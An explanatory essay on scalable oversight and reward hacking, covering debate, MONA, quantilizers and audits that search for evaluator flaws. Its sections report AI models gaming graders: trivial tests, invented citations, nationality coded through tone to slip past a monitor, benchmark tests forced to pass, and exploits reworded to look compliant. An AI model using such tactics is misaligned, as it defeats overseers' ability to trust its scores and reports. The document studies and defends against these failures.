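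In *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers to a human judge. When the judge can't tell whether a claim is true, a debater breaks it into smaller claims and the two argue about one of those, repeating this until they reach a question the judge can answer. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a debater might point out a flaw that its opponent hadn't noticed.

Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and physics problems, and found a tactic they couldn't defeat, which they call an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the error.

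Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. One of these two claims must be false, but a judge who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. He then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

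The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they found nothing that distinguished these from honest ones. The judge could refuse to believe any long argument that fails if any step is wrong, but would then reject many true conclusions.

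So the debaters can know that an argument is wrong without being able to show the judge where the flaw is. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where it is either. A model trained to win debates could learn to make such arguments simply because they win.

### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and in the last round Bob's estimate is compared with the human judge's answer.

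Suppose Alice's argument has four claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true but says they aren't all true. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can defeat the argument without finding the error, so this protection works against a mistake nobody has located.

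This also makes some honest arguments fail, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about each of many steps. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 1,000. But suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

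If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim correctly, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that minimum is 1/256. A large ρ would make the reward too small to be useful in training. If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects the answer.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual ones wrong. Bob's computation may also have to grow with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which is infeasible to compute, so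 training would have to find him some other way.

The protocol treats the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct. If the judge believes that anything formatted like a citation refers to a real book, Bob can't win by challenging a fake citation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

### Messages short enough to check in full

A threat, a clever argument or a strange image might also lead a careful overseer to approve something terrible. *Low-bandwidth oversight*, a design that Christiano and Dai discussed, tries to prevent this by showing the overseer very little at a time. A message of k bits can take only 2ᵏ forms, so if k is small enough, developers can check the overseer's response to every possible message before training begins.

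Christiano estimated that one person spending 30 seconds on each question could get through about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need the following times:

| Length of message | Possible messages | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | under an hour |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | six months |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | over 500 years |

Unlike shared knowledge, this protection doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. An overseer who responds well to all million possible messages will respond well to whichever one arrives, whether a schemer wrote it or a random mutation produced it. The reviewers must be able to recognise a bad response, and the overseer must judge each message without remembering earlier ones, because two 20-bit messages together have about a trillion possible combinations.

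Twenty bits is barely enough for four letters of text, so the overseer can't read even a sentence. Such a narrow channel can leave out information needed to judge an answer. The citation grader, for example, awards the extra point based on one bit, which records whether the answer contains text that looks like a citation. Developers could check both cases in a minute and find that the grader works as programmed. It would still reward invented books, because they produce the same bit as real ones. To tell them apart, the grader would need at least the title, and there are too many possible titles to check in advance.

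A narrow channel can protect an overseer from messages that impair his judgment, but it can't give him information he lacks. Christiano hoped to overcome this limit by dividing the work among many copies of a person. One copy would see a word, another would receive a description of how two parts of a sentence fit together, and no copy would see the whole text.

Even if this works, it loses some abilities. Dai gave the example of translation, which people learn from experience and can't fully explain. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds of division, the group might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He hoped it could still learn to use dictionaries and human experts well.

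### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano called the broader goal *security amplification*, which means combining many copies of an overseer into a group that is harder to fool than any one copy. He wanted it to remove the overseer's weaknesses without anyone having to identify them.

In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire." Nobody knows this, so nobody can tell the agent to avoid the phrase. But if several copies of the agent divide up the text, none of them has to read the whole phrase. They can also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to get them to produce the phrase.

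To measure progress, Christiano asks how hard it is to find an input that makes the overseer fail. Imagine a well-meaning person making up questions at random, using whatever methods occur to them, and let μ(Q) be the probability that they come up with question Q. The complexity of the question is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Each extra bit of search doubles the number of questions the person would expect to make up before reaching Q. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that none of 100 million such questions (about 27 bits) would make a careful overseer fail, but quite uncomfortable assuming this for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits).

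The hope is that breaking up a question produces simpler ones. Suppose each question has 16 parts, and the person who makes up questions spends half their time choosing a part of some other question at random. A part that appears in many questions can then be chosen in many ways. It will be at least as probable as the original question if the original accounts for no more than 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that contain the part. To meet this condition, each part must leave out at least five bits of information about the whole question. If every question ends up in pieces too simple to fool a person, the group is safer than its individual members.

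This measure partly suits a selection process, since a random search also takes longer to find rare inputs. But a trained policy proposes inputs that its training has made likely, and these may include ones that people would almost never think of. The search can also reach a complicated input in stages, as the Go adversary did.

Christiano acknowledged that flaws from the learning process would remain. Consulting so many copies about every decision would take too much computation, so developers would have to train a network to imitate the group, and that training could introduce new weaknesses. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so its difficulty with rings of stones can't have come from a human overseer.

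The group can also go wrong when each member behaves well. One copy might work out what the user wants, and another might ask which behaviour would best achieve it. Each step seems harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues a goal regardless of the user's instructions. Christiano thought people would need to understand this kind of optimization better to avoid it. He later added that his way of dividing the work couldn't amplify security on its own.

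### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Developers can also limit how far optimization moves a policy without learning anything about the evaluator's mistakes. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a base policy by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

Suppose the base policy produces an exploit with probability p. In the worst case, the evaluator ranks every instance of it in the top fraction. The quantilizer discards everything else and multiplies the probabilities of what remains by 1/q so that they add up to one. The probability of the exploit is therefore at most

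p/q

In the citation example, p is 0.001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 invents a source in at most 1 percent of its answers.

Best-of-ten has the same 1 percent limit, but the quantilizer's choices score higher. If no two outputs tie, they average the 95th percentile of the base policy's scores, compared with about the 91st for best-of-ten.

More commonly, developers penalise divergence from the starting policy. By the reweighting formula, a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its undeserved advantage. When Δ is 0.4, this leaves fake citations in about 5 percent of answers with β = 0.1, and in 75 percent with β = 0.05. The table shows what happens with other advantages:

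| Undeserved advantage | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 75% | over 99.9% |

A safe β depends on how much the evaluator overrates the exploit, and nobody knows that when the flaw is unidentified. The quantilizer's limit depends only on how often the base policy produces the exploit, however large the evaluator's error is. A developer may not know that frequency either, but could have good reason to think that a policy trained on careful human work rarely does anything disastrous.

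If the base policy already invents sources in 8 percent of its answers, the limit rises to 80 percent. The base policy also has to stay fixed. If developers train a new policy on the quantilizer's answers and then quantilize that policy, the limit rises from 1 to 10 percent, and a third round removes it. The limit also disappears when an exploit takes three steps and the system quantilizes each one separately, because each step can multiply the probability by ten.

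As with best-of-n, both methods hold back rare good answers as much as rare exploits.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead an action's consequences can count toward its reward in training. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Suppose the citation grader does look up sources, but in a catalogue that the agent can edit. The agent could first add an invented monograph to the catalogue and then cite it.

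Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total of its immediate reward and the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Adding the false entry earns nothing at first, but the later bonus makes it more likely. MONA, which stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, replaces the later rewards with the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

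r₁ + approval₁

The overseer gives this approval without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer thinks are worthwhile. The bonus for the citation no longer reinforces the false entry, so the entry becomes more common only if the overseer approves of it on its own. The overseer can prevent this without knowing why the entry is there, as long as he rates it no higher than an honest one.

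Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned lower scores in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Both versions tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

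In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but said that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

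The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it encouraged the model to mention nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. It apparently avoided the subject even before training, so this tonal code may not have been an attempt to evade the monitor. MONA prevented the code without anyone having to settle that question.

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA prevents exploits within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The original citation grader has the same problem, since the policy can invent a monograph and earn the point in one answer. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Filan that developers who use human feedback typically optimize one response at a time already, so MONA would change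 little for them. Developers can make the steps smaller, but the overseer must still be able to judge each one.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA also stops working if results influence the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision using it. The first model quickly learned to convey nationality to the copy. The training rewarded this even though it was supposed to be short-sighted and no human had approved of the behavior.

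An overseer who predicts results too well can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who asks a prediction market which summaries will lead to high scores. Traders might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works.

Filan pointed out that an exploit is most dangerous when the overseer has partial knowledge. An overseer who doesn't foresee the plan's high score has no reason to reward the exploit, and one who understands how the plan gets that score will disapprove. An overseer who foresees the score without seeing that it depends on a flaw may approve the plan. Lindner thought this combination would be less common than either of the others, but it is how people normally use a measure they trust, and Dai's overseer had the same partial knowledge when he saw the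 alarms stop.

Filan also asked why MONA had prevented the trivial tests, since they were correct and should have scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner's best explanation was that the scoring model, though instructed to check correctness, also scored thorough tests slightly higher. Human overseers might likewise dislike odd behaviour they can't explain. Lindner hadn't run the experiment with a score for correctness alone. In that case, MONA would give the model being trained no reason either to write trivial tests or to avoid them.

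### Good actions that nobody would approve

Christiano objected to Dai that an agent will lose out if it can't use good actions its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this objection also applies to MONA. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed human approval for each move would have struggled to learn it.

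In Go, excluding strange moves that score well would be only a loss, because winning is exactly what the developers want. When the score might be wrong, such a move could be a discovery or an exploit, and a rule that excludes exploits will also exclude many discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer judge by their results. They don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

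The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they wouldn't have played it. He thought some of the openings Go programs introduced were better examples, because people could see their merit only after playing them out for about ten moves. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to measure how far the trained program could surpass its overseer. Neither he nor Lindner knew of a result.

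Lindner expects that an agent trained with MONA could far surpass its overseer, because judging ideas is easier than inventing them. He often recognises excellent ideas in students' research proposals that he would never have had himself. But training would also reinforce proposals that only look excellent to the overseer, and MONA does not prevent this.

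## Can defenders find the flaws first by running the search themselves?

Instead of restricting what a policy can learn, as MONA does, a defender could repair the evaluator before the real training begins. To find the flaws, he can run the selection himself:

1. Copy the policy and the evaluator into an isolated test setting.
2. Train the copied policy, or select among its outputs, until the score has risen a lot.
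3. Examine the highest-scoring outputs and decide which ones don't deserve their scores.
4. Work out what the evaluator gets wrong and repair it.
5. Check that the repaired evaluator still gives good work a high score.
6. Discard the trained copy and repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

With the citation grader, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 ordinary answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an invented source. Once a test run has raised the share of answers with invented sources to half, he needs to read only five. He looks up the books, finds that they don't exist, and has an engineer add a catalogue search.

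Step 3 is the weak point. The search makes fakes common but doesn't mark them, whereas in fuzzing a crash reveals the bug. A reviewer who never looks up a book will see answers that seem well sourced, approve the grader and start the real training. The loop does make careful checking more practical, because a reviewer can spend an hour on each of the 20 best answers but could never do that for every answer in training.

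### Attackers who are told to cheat

Several audits from 2026 make step 3 easier by telling the attacker not to do the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which tells a coding agent to get the highest score it can on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) without solving any of them. A high score must then come from a flaw, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

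BenchJack reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On SWE-bench, where models repair real software, it changed every test result to a pass by putting only nine lines of code in a file that the testing program loads automatically. Alternating attacks with repairs cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. But BenchJack works from a list of eight kinds of flaw drawn from past incidents, so it is probably best at finding the kinds people already know about.

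*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three language models. A hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, a fixer changes the tests to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system undoes the fixer's change. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

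The hacker could read the test code, which the attackers in the final evaluation could not. This helped on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips and the score is

speedup = reference program's time / submitted program's time

One hacker got a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference program. Attackers who couldn't see the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task.

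The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired tests with stronger models, which either chose their own methods or followed exploits from public reports:

| Benchmark | Attack | Success before repairs | Success after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, own methods | 76% | 0% |
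| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, own methods | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, own methods | 39% | 17% |

All the KernelBench tasks share one testing program, so a single repair protects them all. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, which is probably why the repairs worked less well there. On KernelBench, the fixer also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code. The researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save time, and that solution never used the blocked method, so running it didn't reveal the problem.

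### Recognising a hack without a confession

A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task legitimately. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 hacks of 331 tasks by three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but nearly half of that model's passes were legitimate. Defenders therefore have to separate the hacks from the legitimate solutions, and the researchers mostly used another language model to do this.

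They also tested how much such a judge relies on what the attacker writes. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs, the judge caught 82 percent of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but only 44 percent when it saw just the commands and their results. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller detector on the same collection. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 83 percent of hacks with the reasoning and 9 percent without it. A version trained without any reasoning caught 23 percent.

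A policy that came to use an exploit through selection may write nothing that reveals it, so the lower figures are the better guide to step 3. Even those may be too optimistic, because the detector trained without reasoning relied partly on commands that search for the test files, and a policy that cheats unintentionally has no reason to run them.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues came closer to a blind search because they didn't tell their model to cheat. They built 72 simulated settings, each with rules, a role to play and a scoring scheme. They based 32 on real regulations, such as those on insider trading and drug patents, but removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, and for the last 20 they moved those loopholes to invented worlds so that the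 model couldn't rely on what it had read about real institutions.

The policy, a language model with 30 billion parameters, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote plans for earning a high score. A second language model, acting as a simulator, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and awarded points. The policy had no access to the list or to the simulator's rules for what each action would cause.

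A run had ten rounds of six plans. Plans that broke a rule earned nothing, and the others earned

R = η + q

where q is the plan's rank within its round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is 1 if the plan beat the best score from earlier rounds and 0.5 if it didn't. After each round, a language model wrote a new rule, or patch, against every successful exploit and added it to the policy's instructions. To keep earning the full reward, the policy had to find something the patches didn't cover.

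Liu and colleagues then compared the plans with the amendments that regulators had made. On average, the plans exploited 61.25 percent of the loopholes that those amendments closed (the recall), and 90.85 percent of the plans matched at least one amendment (the precision). They used a language model to identify matches, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs.

Three other methods had the same budget of 60 plans but left the model unchanged. One sampled all the plans at once, one prompted the model again in each round with the growing list of patches, and one used evolutionary search, with a language model combining and altering the plans:

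| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations but not on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted setting has one main loophole, so little is left to find after the first success. Simple sampling found nearly nine tenths as many of the historical loopholes as training did, which may matter more to a defender. An audit without training takes much less compute and could be a sensible first step.

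These loopholes are well documented and the model had probably read about many of them, so it may have remembered some of the 61 percent rather than discovered them. A broad plan can also match many amendments at once. In a setting about airline tickets, one plan matched nine of the ten. It recommended booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, taking only hand luggage, and not linking a frequent flyer account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may give such plans too much credit.

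They also tested whether the policy was exploiting the simulator instead of the regulations. They showed the policy 441 pairs of plans, each in both orders, and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, and mostly seemed to favour whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the plans weren't aimed at the simulator's preferences. But training can exploit a quirk that the policy can't predict, which is how the citation grader's fakes spread, so the test doesn't rule out that the policy was exploiting the simulator.

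### Patches that fix the wording

Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. In most of them the scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing to the end. In the drug patent setting, the policy found 64 loopholes, and the list of patches grew to 58.

Many of the patches banned a visible feature of the high-scoring plan but left the underlying mechanism in place. Similarly, if the citation grader were patched to refuse the bonus for monographs from the 1980s, the policy would switch to journals from the 1990s. In the simulations, later plans often kept the same exploit but described it in more compliant-sounding language. This makes step 3 harder with each round, because the surviving exploits are the ones that look most compliant.

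Some patches did address the underlying mechanism. The first patch in the drug patent run stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a competitor by 30 months, as a US law did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, a practice that a 2013 court decision had opened to legal challenge. Later patches resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed.

Penalising divergence from the starting policy did little to improve average recall, which was between 0.67 and 0.73 in three settings, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. Ten short rounds may not have moved the policy far enough for the penalty to matter.

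### Repairing a Go program

The Go program KataGo is a good test of steps 4 to 6 because a lost game is easy to recognise. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring-building exploit that Wang and colleagues had found with a trained adversary.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained rings, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was causing the problem.

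They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New exploit | Program's visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Program gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
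| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won 4 percent at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits won 27 percent at 65,536. But attacks still took relatively little computing power. Training the adversary that used the long ring took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

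After a one-minute explanation of the ring trick, a beginner can defend against rings of any shape. The defended programs learned to handle the rings in their training but still misjudged others. KataGo's developer thinks there are so many kinds of fight involving a ring that each adversary settles on one or two that work and gains little from finding the rest. The defender therefore has to repair what each search finds and then search again, and in the nine-round experiment the searches took 18 times as much computing power as the repairs.

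Similar results have appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut that attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a newly trained attacker found a different weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies for the fighting game Street Fighter produced by several training methods, including some meant to make policies hard to exploit. A newly trained opponent eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

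The citation grader is easier to repair than a neural network because it is an ordinary program. An engineer who understands the flaw can write one rule that covers every book, whereas a neural network has to learn the rule from examples and may learn a narrower one.

### Asking the model to report its exploits

A simple proposal has the policy label its own exploits to try to solve the recognition problem. Before the real training, developers do one run with a prompt that describes the task as a security test and asks the model to look for unintended exploits. The prompt tells the model to write "CHEAT:" with an explanation whenever it finds one, and then use the exploit. The developers search the answers for that word, check which exploits are real, repair the evaluator and continue until no new ones appear. They then train again with a normal prompt.

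The researcher who proposed this method had barely tested it. It worked in one training environment, and the researcher hoped only that it would remove the exploits a model is "consciously" aware of. One illustration, in which a model announces that it will make up a citation, was hypothetical. The researcher also expected the method to work less well where people do the scoring.

The reweighting formula suggests that the labels would last if labelled and unlabelled fakes got the same score, because training would then multiply both by the same factor and the labelled share would not change. The developers should therefore remove the label before the grader sees the answer, since the grader might mark the answer down for it. The proposal also suggests a small bonus for reporting a real exploit, which would make labelled fakes spread faster than unlabelled ones.

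But the model can't label a fake that it doesn't recognize as one. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that a model probably wouldn't report habits it had before training, or ones it can carry out without reasoning, much as people struggle to announce their own hand gestures. Liu and colleagues' results support this concern. When they asked the policy to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative and often missed those that depended on vague procedures or on how institutions interact.

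Such a prompt can still make the search faster. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models got much better at the new exploits only when the prompt asked them to hack, while GPT-OSS models improved with or without the request. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes a training prompt much like the proposed one, which explains that the run is meant to test environments and that reward hacking is therefore helpful. The same paper describes six small environments in which a monitor could detect only some of the hacks. The researchers chose conditions in which penalising the visible hacks failed to suppress the others, so the environments demonstrate this failure but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

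### How hard does the defender have to search?

A short test run can miss an exploit that the real training will make common. In the citation example, fakes reach half of all answers after about 1,266 units of plain policy-gradient training. If a test stops halfway to that point, only 0.2 percent of answers contain fakes, and if it stops 90 percent of the way, about 1 percent do. A reviewer could easily see no fakes in either case and conclude that the grader is sound.

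A defender can use less training than the real run if the search gets a better start. A prompt that raises the base rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred shortens the wait from 1,266 units to 135. Access to the evaluator's code also helps, as it did on KernelBench, where a weaker model's repairs stopped two stronger models. But the stronger models were only prompted to attack, not trained against the repaired tests. In Go, defended programs held up against adversaries they had already met but lost to newly trained ones. The zeros on KernelBench are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the repairs would hold up under reinforcement learning.

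The starting policy matters too. Lyu and colleagues found that the first flaw a policy exploits depends partly on how it already behaves. A defender who searches with a different model may therefore repair flaws that the real policy would never exploit and miss ones that it would. The safest choice is to search with a copy of the real policy, along with some other models for variety.

Suppose a test produces 100,000 answers and a careful check of all of them finds no exploit. The defender can then be 95 percent confident that the exploit's average rate in the test was below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, real training with ten million answers could still produce about 300 examples of the exploit, and training can strengthen a behaviour from far fewer. In their stopping rule, Zhong and colleagues accordingly call a task only "robust against the current hacker".

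Defenders can measure part of this problem by planting flaws themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two ways to cheat, a hidden solution and readable test files, to a suite of 89 tasks and reliably records whether an agent uses them. A defender could likewise plant a flaw in the citation grader without telling the reviewers. This would show whether the search is strong enough to find the flaw and whether the reviewers catch answers that exploit it. However, the benchmark detects only the hacks its designers planted, and a team that doesn't think to check whether cited books exist is unlikely to plant a flaw involving made-up ones.
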